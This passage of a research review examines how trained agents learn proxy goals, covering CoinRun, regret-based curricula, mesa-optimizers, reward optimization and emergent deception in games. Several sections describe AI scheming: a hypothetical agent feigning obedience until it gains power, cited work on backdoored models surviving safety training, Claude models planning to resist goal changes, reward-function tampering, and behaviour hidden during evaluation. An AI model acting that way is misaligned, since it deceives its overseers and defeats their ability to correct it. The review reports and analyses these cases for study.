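The keys-and-chests experiment, which the first section described in terms of boxes, is closer to the foragers' case than CoinRun is. Its proxy, collecting keys, was a means to the reward, while CoinRun's was a direction. The test had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already held.

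The share of training levels that must distinguish the intended goal from the proxy varies between environments, so 2% is not a general threshold. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid mazes and varied this share from one in 100,000 to one in ten. In one maze, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. In another, the cheese usually lay on a dish. The third was a version of keys and chests. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, the mouse learned to follow the cheese rather than the dish once about 1% of levels separated them. The other two mazes required about 10%.

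Training levels also have to vary in the right way. In a similar maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese around within a region in one corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though "go to the corner" was no longer a perfect proxy. All of the levels varied in layout, which helped the agents learn to navigate well but didn't teach them what to navigate towards.

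### Searching for the situations that matter

If distinguishing situations are rare, a training method could go looking for them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this by means of regret, the gap between the best possible return in a situation θ and what the policy gets:

$$G^R(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi'; \theta) - V^R(\pi; \theta)$$

A policy that ignores the true goal has high regret wherever the two goals part. An adversary that picks training situations for high regret will therefore keep presenting those situations until the policy changes. In the ideal version, the adversary picks the worst distribution of situations for each policy, and training looks for the policy whose worst case is least bad:

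$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda G^R(\pi; \Lambda)$$

Theorem 2 is that any policy within ε of this minimum satisfies

$$V^R(\pi; \Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi'; \Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) - \varepsilon$$

for every deployment distribution over the same set of situations. The reason is simple. The theorem assumes that the policy can see which situation it is in, so some policy is optimal in all of them, and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has regret of at most ε everywhere, however rare the situation was in the original training mix.

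The guarantee covers only situations that the adversary can produce, and it requires the reward to be correct even in rare situations. Only a weaker guarantee holds when the agent cannot see everything, which was presumably the case for the foragers.

The adversaries in the experiments were imperfect. One could only replay levels it had already drawn at random, while a more flexible one, ACCEL, also edited them. In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, every regret-based method learned the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing levels, while ordinary training needed about 10%. ACCEL learned the right goal in all three mazes at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, down to one in 100,000, but only when the researchers computed the best possible return for it.

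Without that help, ACCEL had to estimate the best possible return on a level from the highest score the agent had reached there. In keys and chests, this worked so badly that ordinary training did better. The agent rarely reaches a high score by chance when chests are scarce, so the levels that mattered appeared to have little regret. When training contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create some.

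Agents in an autocurriculum also create new situations for one another, and these may correct some wrong goals. For example, rivals can exploit a forager that is too attached to its allies, leaving it with less food. But a zero-sum opponent tries to lower the agent's score, whereas the adversary tries to raise its regret. The opponent may prefer a situation in which nobody could score well, and there the agent's goal makes little difference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that, for this reason, training on situations chosen to minimise the agent's return, rather than maximise its regret, can leave a wrong goal in place. The theorem therefore doesn't justify relying on rivals to correct an agent's goal.

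### Why a network might learn the means

In CoinRun's original levels, "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward, so something other than reward must have favoured going right. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy depends on simpler features or is achieved more often. "Get keys" is an example of the second kind, because an agent needs a key before it can open a chest and so can achieve "get keys" sooner.

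Hubinger and colleagues suggest a further reason, which applies to networks that plan. They use the term mesa-optimizer for a network that searches for actions that do well by an objective of its own. A forager of this kind that valued only food would have to work out in each situation whether an ally or a tool would lead to food. A forager that valued allies directly could skip this step because the reasoning would already have been done during training, which Hubinger and colleagues call pre-computation. As an extreme case, they describe a child who cares only about reproducing and so must infer that a stubbed toe would slightly lower its chances twenty years later.

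On this account, an agent that pursues a proxy can earn more training reward than one that pursues the true goal, because the proxy frees computation for better plans. This advantage grows with the complexity of the environment, but it depends on a fairly stable link between proxy and reward, which is hard to maintain in an autocurriculum. Locking boxes stops working when opponents find a way round it, whereas controlling useful objects probably helps against many kinds of opponent. If so, training against changing opponents would gradually remove narrow proxies and leave general ones.

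There are two ways in which a proxy and the reward can rise together. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate them with cleaning robots:

- A robot that values sweeping dusty floors cleans them as a side effect. If it gets the chance, it will scatter the dust and sweep again.
- A robot that values dust in its vacuum cleaner cleans floors as a means. It will empty a potted plant if that yields more dust.

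A forager that values allies might collect more food because its allies help, or because food attracts allies. A forager that collects food to attract allies would look especially devoted to food in training.

Pressure to use less computation can have opposing effects. In a comment on *The Inner Alignment Problem* (2019), the forum version of this argument, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observed that whatever favours simple heuristics makes a network less likely to become a planner, but more likely to plan towards a proxy if it does become one. Hubinger replied that this was true in general, though not in every case. The argument from pre-computation remains theoretical. The agents in CoinRun may not plan towards anything, and Langosco and colleagues say that their results don't demonstrate an inner search.

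### Ngo's argument about persistent goals

In *Multi-agent safety*, Ngo worries about proxies that stay useful in almost every situation. He expects these to include gathering resources and building coalitions when agents are trained in competitive and cooperative settings. Training would reinforce these motivations over a very long period, and the agent would keep them through the much shorter fine-tuning that prepares it for real work.

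Ngo gives the example of fine-tuning such an agent to be a CEO who doesn't hoard resources for itself. The agent could lose its goal of amassing resources, or it could keep the goal and realise that the best way to achieve it is to feign obedience until it has more power. The agent would look like a good CEO either way, but Ngo thinks the second outcome is more likely because it takes only one additional inference, while the first means removing a goal that training has repeatedly reinforced.

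Ngo's account of how a useful behaviour becomes a goal resembles the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some subgoals, such as acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. Ngo distinguishes the two in a footnote. Bostrom's argument is about an agent that already has goals, while Ngo's is about how training gives an agent its goals. Bostrom's forager would gather tools because it wants food, and would stop if tools no longer helped. Ngo's forager has come to want resources for their own sake, so it would carry on. The formal results on power-seeking that Ngo and colleagues cite show that optimal policies for randomly chosen rewards tend to move towards states with more options. These results support Bostrom's claim, but they don't show that an instrumental goal turns into a final one.

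How widely useful these motivations are depends on the game. Players in a two-player zero-sum game have nobody to form a coalition with, and players in Kuhn poker have nothing to stockpile. Ngo has in mind large open-ended worlds, where these motivations are much more likely to be widely useful. Even there, extra tools are at some point no longer worth the effort of collecting them, and a forager that kept collecting them would lose food. If that happened often in training, it would be a distinguishing situation.

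The step from "useful in nearly every situation" to "a goal" is weaker. Ngo and colleagues later proposed the rule of thumb that, all else equal, policies are more likely to learn goals that are more consistently correlated with reward. In a world with one fixed reward for food, this rule favours food, because food correlates perfectly with reward and resources can at best do the same. The rule favours resources if the reward changes from task to task, say from food to shelter to winning races, and resources help with all of them. Resources could also be the more likely goal if they are easier to represent or to plan towards, as Hubinger and colleagues would expect. Otherwise an agent might just as well learn resource-gathering as a skill and use it only when it helps. The keys and chests experiment shows that a means can become an end under a single fixed reward, but not how often this happens.

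The claim about fine-tuning holds only if the agent is quite sophisticated. An agent that wants resources but looks only a step ahead will take them during fine-tuning, lose reward, and change. To protect its goal, it has to understand that it is in training and care about what happens afterwards. Ngo and colleagues call this deceptive alignment, and the 2025 revision of their paper cites two relevant experiments from 2024. In one, researchers deliberately trained language models to misbehave when the date indicated that they were in deployment, and the behaviour often survived safety training, especially in the largest models. In the other, Claude models explicitly planned to keep later training from changing their goals. So unwanted behaviour can persist, and some models do reason as Ngo and colleagues described, but neither result shows that a long period of competition would produce the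 goal in the first place.

Another experiment in the same revision suggests the opposite. Researchers fine-tuned language models on insecure computer code, and the models began to behave harmfully in unrelated areas. Narrow fine-tuning can evidently change broad dispositions. This makes it less safe to assume that dispositions from early training are hard to change, but it isn't reassuring, because the models changed for the worse.

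Ngo also assumes that the multi-agent stage comes first and lasts longest. For language models such as those of He and colleagues, games are a short stage after training on text, so by Ngo's reasoning the dispositions learned from text would be the ones likely to persist. Ngo said that GPT-3 came closest to his picture among the systems of 2020, but he wasn't sure it was useful to describe it as having motivations. His argument would apply more strongly if developers made the game stage much longer, or trained agents in simulated societies from the start.

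### Reward itself, or a bundle of habits

In his essay, Turner says he doesn't expect training on reward to produce reward optimizers by default, although people commonly assume that it will make agents want reward. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward, like a forager that would rather alter its food counter than find food. A forager that doesn't know about the counter has no thoughts about it for training to strengthen, but it has many tendencies related to food. If it later learns about the counter, it may avoid tampering, because that would turn it into an agent that no longer looks for food.

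Turner argues that when training selects for high reward, it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching the one red object in a maze, training also selects for reaching red objects. We therefore can't tell from selection alone whether the agent will pursue reward or red objects. *Two notions of a goal* draws a similar distinction between a success metric, which scores an agent, and a target state, which the agent acts to bring about. The foragers' success metric is the food count. Feedback based on it gives them target states, which could be any of the candidates in the table.

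Turner's argument is strongest for an agent trained from scratch. He later restricted it to model-free policy-gradient methods, and he acknowledged from the beginning that he hadn't analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model. That is now the usual case, and it weakens his argument about early training because a pretrained model has read about rewards before it receives one. Ngo and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which language models rewarded for milder kinds of cheating occasionally went on to edit their own reward function, without having been trained to do so. This shows that the models could pursue reward directly, but such occasional behaviour falls well short of showing that reward was their main goal.

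Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioral selection model (2025) treats the question as one about survival. It asks which patterns of computation, by acting as they do in training, cause training to keep them. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes several answers:

- Fitness-seekers want reward, or want to still be influential after training, for its own sake.
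- Schemers want influence after training as a means to some other long-term goal, which could be almost anything.
- Kludges pursue a collection of proxies that fitted the training tasks.

The forager with a bundle of habits is close to a kludge, and Ngo's CEO is a schemer. If kludges, schemers and reward-seekers were each as good as possible at getting selected, they would all behave identically in training, even exploiting the same loopholes, but they would differ afterwards. The follow-up argues that a capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward as they became available, whereas a kludge is unlikely to competently pursue strategies far outside its training.

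Ngo's argument therefore describes one of several possibilities, and the model's account of behaviour isn't enough to choose between them. The follow-up also acknowledges that the model leaves out what may turn out to be the main influence, AI systems reflecting on their own motivations. It predicts that cultural processes among AI systems will matter too, once those systems are coherent enough to take part. Agents that talk to one another and remember what they hear could therefore develop goals that their original reward doesn't explain.

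Some evidence counts against the pure-kludge view of language models. Ngo and colleagues cite work from 2025 that found broad and fairly coherent preferences in recent models, and more capable models had more coherent preferences. However, having coherent stated preferences is a weaker property than pursuing a goal through a long task, and those models did not get their preferences from playing games.

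### Testing for a goal

The most direct way to test which goal an agent has learned is to put it in a situation where the possible goals would lead to different behaviour. Langosco and colleagues thought the CoinRun agent might have learned either to move right or to head for the wall at the end of each level, so they made the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, which rules out the wall as its destination.

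Such a test separates only the goals that the experimenter has thought of. In another maze, agents had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, and the reward had not determined whether colour or shape was the right goal. The experimenters then offered them a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding runs where the red line blocked the way, the agents went for the gem 89% of the time. This shows that colour mattered more than shape, but "yellow things" may still be the wrong description of their goal in a room that contains something else yellow.

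There is also the prior question of whether the agent has any goal. Langosco and colleagues treat this as a comparison between two explanations of a run τ. One is that an agent was heading for some goal, and the other is that a device was carrying out a fixed rule. They count a policy as misgeneralizing its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and, on average over its runs,

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

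They tried this in a small grid where any accessible square could be the goal. The estimated probability that a run came from an agent was 0.9999 when the run went to the goal's old position, and 0.07 when it got stuck after the start position changed. The calculation requires a list of possible goals with a prior probability for each, and it becomes intractable outside small grids. Langosco and colleagues add that multi-agent systems don't fit naturally into the framework, which is a serious limitation when applying it to the foragers.

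*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If that is right, a test can show that "it is after allies" predicts an agent's behaviour better than "it is after food", but not that the agent has that goal independently of how anyone describes it.

An experimenter can test for goals that involve other agents by changing the partners. To find out whether a forager values allies for their own sake, one could pair it with a partner that never helps, in a world where working alone brings more food. A forager that wants food should leave once it has had time to learn that it would get more alone, while one that wants allies should stay even though it gets less. A forager that wants to win might stay with a weak partner but turn on a strong one, so varying the partner's strength also helps.

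A test with new partners measures an agent's skill and knowledge as well as its goals, which makes the results hard to interpret. The racing drones that had learned to avoid their training partners did much worse against unfamiliar ones, but this isn't evidence that their goals had changed. Similarly, a forager might stay with a useless partner because it can't tell that the partner is useless. The experimenter would first have to show, in a separate task, that the forager can recognise a partner that doesn't help. Using several kinds of unfamiliar partner would also help, since one may happen to resemble a helpful partner from training.

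Agents may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Ngo and colleagues mention digital organisms that evolved to recognise an evaluation, stop an unwanted behaviour during it, and resume that behaviour afterwards. These organisms didn't understand what an evaluation was, so the problem can arise without a scheming agent. Capable agents are harder still to test, because the most informative situation may be one in which the agent could do real damage.

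Looking inside the network could in principle avoid some of these problems. Arghal and colleagues decoded upcoming moves, and other researchers have found chess concepts such as king safety inside AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. But a network can represent something without pursuing it. A forager needs to represent its rivals' food to compete with them, whether or not it has a goal about how much they eat. Researchers can get better evidence by altering the part of the network that seems to stand for allies. If the forager then seeks out different companions, that part at least influences the choice, though they still have to check whether it has the same influence in other situations.

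The CoinRun training method used two components, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic can mislead a researcher about the agent's goal, even though it is an obvious place to look. Across 950 images, its estimates were highest near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. In the permeable-wall test, the critic gave its highest estimate just before the agent reached the wall, but the actor kept running past the wall.

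## Rewards found by evolution and by search

An agent's goal is hard to find inside its network because it isn't labelled. Part of what drives the agents is easier to read in a few experiments where a search process chose each agent's internal reward. The agent learns from this reward, but the search selects on a different, more distant score, such as survival or winning. The internal reward is a small set of numbers, so researchers can look up which drives helped agents towards that score.

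Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether simulated organisms could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. Each organism had one network that chose its actions and another that evaluated its situation, and evolution set the starting weights of both. Populations that combined learning with evolution were better at surviving to the end of the simulation than populations with only one of the two. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argued that an animal's way of evaluating its actions has to evolve along with the actions. An animal learns to avoid injuries because they hurt, without needing to know how they affect its number of offspring.

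### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made the question precise. Take a learning agent A, a set $\mathcal{R}_A$ of reward functions it could have, and a distribution P of environments. An agent that lives in environment E and learns from reward r produces a history h, the record of everything it did and encountered. A fitness function F gives each history a score. The optimal reward is the one that gives the highest expected fitness:

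$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P} \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim A(r),\, E} \, [F(h)]$$

The obvious candidate for r is fitness itself, but the definition doesn't require the two to match, and in the experiments they didn't.

In one experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for each step on which it was not hungry. A meal stopped its hunger for a single step. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink thirst returned with probability 0.1 at each step. The corners changed from one lifetime to the next. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a fixed reward for every combination of hunger and thirst. This one did best:

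| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | –0.05 | –0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent with this reward loses an extra 0.04 per step for being thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best one based only on hunger had such a penalty, and 0.04 was about the best size. Thirst returns after ten steps on average, so a drink spares a hungry agent roughly 0.4 in penalties, a little less than it gains from one meal. With much larger penalties, agents spent far more of their time not thirsty but ate too little.

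An agent with enough experience wouldn't need the penalty. The learning algorithm in this experiment finds the best policy for any reward if given enough time, so even an agent rewarded only for eating would eventually learn to drink first. The penalty helps because the agent has a finite life and explores partly at random. The best internal reward differs from fitness because it compensates for these limits. Hubinger and colleagues expected planning networks to adopt proxies for a similar reason, to save computation.

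Singh and colleagues point out that the agent adapts in two ways. The search builds into the reward what is true in every environment, that water helps, and the agent learns what is specific to its own environment, such as where the water is. This resembles Ngo's expectation that agents will come to value whatever stays useful across nearly all situations, although here the value came from a search over rewards rather than from training.

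Their second experiment produced something like curiosity. Food was inside boxes, and the agent had to open a box and eat at once, before the food escaped. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best reward function still penalized a hungry agent less for a half-opened box than for a closed one (–0.01 versus –0.05). Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives learning to open empty boxes, and they ate at a nearly constant rate as soon as food appeared. Agents with the best hunger-based reward had to learn about boxes from that point on. During the first half, opening boxes would have looked useless, much like the surplus keys collected by the CoinRun researchers' agent, but it later helped the agents get food.

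### Capture the Flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) applied the idea at a much larger scale in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*. Their agents played Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two played on randomly generated maps and had five minutes to carry the other team's flag to their own base as often as they could. Tagging an opponent sent them back to base and made them drop any flag they were carrying.

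Each agent took 4,500 actions per match, and agents that received a reward only for the final result learned nothing. The researchers therefore gave every agent its own table of weights for 13 game events. Training had two nested parts:

$$J_{\text{inner}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \, w(\rho_t)\Big] \qquad\qquad J_{\text{outer}} = \Pr(\text{the agent's team wins})$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the game event at step t and $w(\rho_t)$ is the agent's weight on it. Reinforcement learning changed the policy to increase the inner quantity, while evolution changed the weights to increase the outer one. When one of the 30 agents in the population was clearly weaker than another, it copied the stronger agent's network, weights and training settings. Each copied setting then had a 5% chance of moving up or down by 20%.

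The main alternative was a fixed reward taken from the default points in Quake. The two compare as follows:

| Event | Sign of the evolved weight | Fixed Quake points |
|---|---|---|
| Agent captures the flag | + | 6 |
| Teammate captures the flag | + | 5 |
| Agent tags an opponent who has the flag | + | 2 |
| Agent picks up a flag, returns a flag, or tags an opponent without one | + | 1 each |
| Teammate picks up or returns a flag | + | 0 |
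| Agent gets tagged, with or without the flag | – | 0 |
| Opponents capture, pick up or return a flag | – | 0 |

Early in training, the agents' rewards put a large weight on picking up the opponents' flag. This weight later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing capture both doubled. As that penalty grew, the agents defended their home base more often. The most useful rewards therefore depended on the stage of training, because beginners need a reason to go and get the flag, but experts facing other experts gain more from stopping them.

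The best comparison for measuring the effect of evolved rewards is between two types of agent with the same network design, both trained in a population. One type used the Quake points as its reward, and the other evolved its reward weights. In a test without opponents, where two copies of an agent fetched flags together, the first type averaged 14 flags per match and the second averaged 23. Agents that also had an additional memory system averaged 37, and they won more often than strong human players on maps that were new to both.

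Evolution may not account for all of the gain from 14 to 23. The Quake points give no weight to seven of the 13 events, including every success by the other team. The researchers gave the evolving agents a non-zero weight on all 13 and chose by hand whether each was positive or negative. Each mutation only scaled a weight by 20%, so evolution could change how much an event mattered but not whether it counted as good or bad. The researchers' comparisons didn't include an agent with unevolved weights on all 13 events, which would have separated the effect of evolution from the effect of weighting more events.

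The final weights are also an incomplete record of what trained the agents. An agent that copied a stronger one inherited a network trained under earlier weights, which gave more reward for picking up the flag. Some behaviour was not among the 13 weighted events. For example, agents often followed their teammates midway through training and then mostly stopped.

### Drives that evolve in groups

In Capture the Flag, teammates win or lose together. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) used mixed-motive games, in which each agent does better by leaving the work to others. In Cleanup, five players collect apples worth one point each, but apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby, so greedy players deplete the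 field. Players in both games can also give up one point to make another player lose 50.

Each agent learned from the sum of its own points and an internal social reward:

$$r_i = r_i^E + \mathbf{v}^{\top} \sigma\!\left(\mathbf{W}^{\top} \mathbf{f}_i + \mathbf{b}\right)$$

The first term is the points that player i receives from the game. The second comes from a network with two hidden units, where σ sets negative values to zero. Its input $\mathbf{f}_i$ lists each player's recent points, which fade by 2.5% per step. Evolution adjusted **W**, **v** and **b**, so it could make other players' recent points raise, lower or have no effect on an agent's reward.

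Wang and colleagues varied what evolution selected and who played with whom:

| Internal social reward | Grouping of players | Total points |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 in Cleanup, 400 in Harvest |
| None | By recent cooperativeness | The same |
| One per agent, selected by that agent's points | Random | No better in Cleanup, somewhat better in Harvest |
| One per agent, selected by that agent's points | By recent cooperativeness | Very high |
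| One for all five players, selected by the group's points | Random | About as high |

Individual selection fails with random groups because cleaning helps the group but lowers the cleaner's own score. Suppose that an agent gives up four apples it could have picked in order to clean, and that the cleaning lets each of the five players, itself included, pick two more. The group gains six apples, but the cleaner ends up with two fewer apples while the other four players each get two more. Selection on individual scores therefore removes the drive to clean.

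If all five players have the drive, each gives up four apples and gains ten. Under the shared scheme, all five always have the same social reward, which competes with the social rewards of other groups. A drive that helps the group then spreads, even though evolution still selects the policies by each agent's own points. Grouping cooperative agents together has a similar effect, since cleaners mostly meet cleaners. But it requires a reliable sign of who cooperates, which the researchers supplied in Cleanup by counting cleaning steps. Grouping had no effect when agents had no social reward that could evolve.

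In the winning networks for Cleanup, one of the two output weights in **v** ended up near zero. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a simple drive that makes other players' rewards rewarding in themselves. In the winning networks for Harvest, both weights were large and had opposite signs. The researchers suggest that Harvest needed a more complicated preference to stop agents from taking too many apples. Even in a network this small, the weights need interpretation, and the explanation for Harvest is tentative.

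These results show that a game's class does not alone determine the drives it produces. Cleanup's rules and rewards stayed the same, but agents evolved selfish or generous drives depending on which score evolution used and how players were matched. The experiment also made generosity easier to evolve than it might otherwise be, because every agent's social reward used perfect information about what the others were earning.

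### The human case

Ngo used human evolution as a precedent for the foragers, and it looks like a much larger version of these experiments. Natural selection favoured whatever led to more surviving descendants, but people evolved hunger, curiosity and loyalty to their friends, and hardly anyone consciously aims to spread their genes. The simulations above show how each of those drives could arise. Hunger and thirst guide an animal that can't work out what its body needs, curiosity prepares it for future opportunities, and loyalty can help when cooperators mostly deal with one another. In *Shaping safer goals*, Ngo suggested that humans would have become more altruistic if they could have observed one another's brains directly. That fits the results of Wang and colleagues, whose agents evolved generosity under individual selection only when the matchmaker had information about who was cooperative.

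It is tempting to conclude that agents trained on food won't want food, just as people selected for fitness don't want fitness. This treats the forager's reward as the counterpart of fitness, but it is at least as close to hunger:

| | Humans | Capture the Flag | Ngo's foragers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score used for selection | Descendants | Wins | None, unless developers also choose among trained agents |
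| Signal that teaches the individual | Pleasure, pain, hunger | Weights on 13 events | Food count |
| What the individual learns | Tastes, habits, plans | A policy | A policy |

Evolution shapes a genome, which builds a reward system, which then trains the brain over a lifetime. Gradient descent on a food reward has no such middle layer and changes the policy directly after each batch of experience, much as pleasure and pain train an animal. People often end up wanting things close to what their reward system responds to, such as food and company, so by this comparison a forager might well come to want food, or something that reliably came with it. The analogy with fitness suits the Capture the Flag agents much better, because they had both an outer score and an evolved inner reward.

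There are other differences, and they don't all point the same way:

- **Feedback.** Selection gets a few bits of information from a whole lifetime, namely whether an organism reproduced and how often. A gradient update can adjust every weight in a network after a few minutes of play. This should give training a finer grip on what an agent pursues, at least where training separates the possible goals.
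- **Available concepts.** No early human could have aimed at genetic fitness, because nobody had the concept of a gene. Foragers can see food, and pretrained language models already know about reward. The absence of fitness-seeking in humans is therefore weak evidence that trained models won't seek reward.
- **Order.** An animal that understood its predators perfectly but had no urge to avoid them would leave few descendants, so drives had to come before much intelligence. Language models that train on games go through this in reverse, with knowledge first and game rewards later.
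- **Inheritance.** A child inherits almost nothing of what its parents learned. An agent in Capture the Flag that copied a stronger one received everything the other had learned, so habits as well as drives passed down the line.
- **Satiety.** Food is worth less to an animal that has just eaten. Each item adds the same amount to the forager's count however many it already has, so its reward never gives it a reason to stop.

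The last difference gives some support to Ngo's worry about hoarding. The feedback difference counts against treating human evolution as a forecast, since developers can intervene in training far more often and more precisely than selection can. Human evolution shows that selection on one score can produce capable minds that care about other things. It is much weaker evidence about what else a network trained by gradient descent would care about, or how often such a network would come to care about something other than its score.

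### From the reward to the agent

Researchers can read an agent's reward and still not know its goal. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal from a readable reward, and the same could happen with an evolved one. In Cleanup, an agent that is rewarded when others collect apples might come to care about their success, or it might only learn to clean whenever the water is dirty. To find out which, a researcher would need to test it where the two goals lead to different behavior, such as in a version of the game where cleaning no longer makes apples grow.

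The numbers do show which way training pushes the agent. If its reward includes a thirst penalty, further training will keep pushing it to drink, even in a world where thirst no longer prevents eating. An ordinary network rewarded only for food would gradually lose the habit of drinking if training continued in such a world, because drinking would take time and earn no reward. An evolved drive is therefore stable in a way that a learned habit needn't be. Ngo's argument about persistent goals requires networks to acquire something similarly stable without anyone writing it into the reward, and none of these experiments shows that they do.

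The searches could also find only the drives that their designers had allowed for. Singh and colleagues let the search reward combinations of hunger and thirst, or of hunger and open boxes. Jaderberg and colleagues let it reward 13 events, and Wang and colleagues let it use the other players' recent points. None of them included a term for owning tools, holding territory or keeping allies, so no agent could have evolved a direct drive for the resources and coalitions that Ngo worried about. A search that included such terms, run in worlds where resources vary in usefulness, would show when a drive to accumulate them raises an agent's score and when it lowers it. It would not show whether gradient descent builds the same drive into a policy.

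## Which goals competition favours: the evidence

A competitive game rewards whatever beats the other players, which can include misleading or disabling them. An agent trained on such a game may do these things only when they help it win, or it may keep doing them elsewhere. Experiments since 2017 have repeatedly shown agents learning to deceive or attack under rewards that were not explicitly for either, but few tested whether the behaviour continued with a new opponent or outside the game.

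### Feigned interest, tagging and broken promises

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to bargain in English. Two players divided a small pool of books, hats and balls. The whole pool was worth 10 points to each player, but they valued the items differently and could not see each other's values. If they failed to agree, both scored zero. The agents first learned to imitate human negotiations. The researchers then rewarded an agent for its own score while it bargained with a frozen copy of the imitation model.

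Lewis and colleagues found numerous cases in which an agent showed interest in an item that was worthless to it and later gave the item up as a "compromise". In one dialogue, only the two hats had any value to the agent. It first asked for everything except the ball. When the human refused, it asked for just the hats, let the human have the rest, and scored the full 10 points. The people in the training dialogues were generally honest, so the agents probably didn't learn the tactic from imitation alone. But the researchers gave no rate for it, and an agent that opens by asking for nearly everything, whatever the items are worth to it, could produce the same dialogue. The agent in the example also simulated how the conversation might continue before each message, so the reward training may not have been the only cause.

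The agents' tougher bargaining worked mainly on the partner they had trained with, a frozen model. With failed negotiations counted as zero, the reward-trained agent averaged 7.1 points against this model, while an agent trained only by imitation averaged 5.4. Against people, the reward-trained agent did slightly worse than the imitation-trained one, averaging 4.3 points to 4.7. Agents trained or set to maximise their score tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. The frozen model often gave in, but people often preferred to walk away without a deal.

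Researchers still use the game, though not always in a way that would reveal an emergent tactic. *IB-RL* (2026) prompts language models to concede low-value items strategically, so a model that does so may just be following instructions.

Aggression can emerge in much the same way. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced a game called Gathering, in which two agents collect apples worth one point each. Either agent can fire a beam, and hitting the other twice tags it, removing it from the game for a while. Tagging earns no points, so its only benefit is having the apples to oneself. The researchers trained agents for 40 million steps in versions of the game that differed in how fast apples grew back and how long a tagged agent stayed out. The agents fired more often when apples were scarce or when a tag removed the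 rival for longer.

One would expect that pattern if tagging were only a means to get apples. However, these firing rates compare agents that learned in different versions of the game, so they can't be used to determine whether an agent that learned to fire when apples were scarce would stop once they became plentiful. Testing that would distinguish a means from a goal. Researchers still use Gathering to test whether agents share or fight, for example in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026).

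Cicero, which Meta built in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy, led to a dispute about what counts as deception. Players of Diplomacy negotiate alliances in private and are free to break them. Meta's researchers said they had designed Cicero to be largely honest, while critics pointed to games in which it had broken its promises. A paper by He and colleagues describes the system as a dialogue model combined with strategic planning. Such a system can make a promise that matches its plan at the time and later change the plan, so a broken promise alone doesn't show that it meant to deceive anyone.

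### Training on hidden-role games

The experiment by He and colleagues gives the most detailed recent evidence of what models learn when rewarded for winning. They trained models on three hidden-role games (Werewolves, Undercover and Insider) and kept three other games (Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon) for testing. In Werewolves, two werewolves secretly kill a player each night, and each day the surviving players talk and then vote to execute someone. One villager, the Seer, learns each night whether a chosen player is a werewolf. Undercover and Insider depend on secret words.

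Their main model was Qwen3-4B, a small language model. It first imitated turns from games that stronger models had won. In the reinforcement learning stage it then played one seat, frozen copies of the imitation-trained model played its teammates, and a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, played the opposing team. The model played each starting position eight times, and every turn it took in playthrough i received the weight

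$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is the result of that playthrough, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight results. Suppose that a win counts as +1 and a loss as –1, and that the model wins six times out of eight. Each turn in a winning game then gets a weight of about +0.58, and each turn in a losing game gets –1.73. A lie told on the way to a win gets the same positive weight as a correct vote.

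These are the model's win rates against Gemma-3-27B, in per cent:

| | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three training games | 33.3 | 56.7 | 81.1 | 85.6 |
| Three held-out games | 38.6 | 39.7 | 54.4 | 44.7 |

By 180 updates, imitation accounts for about half of the improvement on the training games but almost none of it on the held-out games. The improvement on the held-out games came mostly from the reward for winning, at least for a time. This result is more favourable than that of Zhang and colleagues, who found that rewards for winning and losing alone did not reliably teach social deduction.

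The 54.4% win rate is probably an overestimate. He and colleagues reported the main run's result from the point where it did best on the held-out games. When they repeated the run, the held-out win rate reached 51.4% after 60 updates but had fallen back to 38.1% by 180. Ten further runs, which used half as many games per update, ended at 45.8% on average. A gain of about 6 percentage points over imitation therefore seems more typical than one of 15.

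The improvement was also narrow. In a tournament of 17 competitive games, the trained model's Elo rating rose by 42 points, but the gain came from hidden-role games. Its ratings in bluffing games, social-strategy games and simple matrix games did not change significantly.

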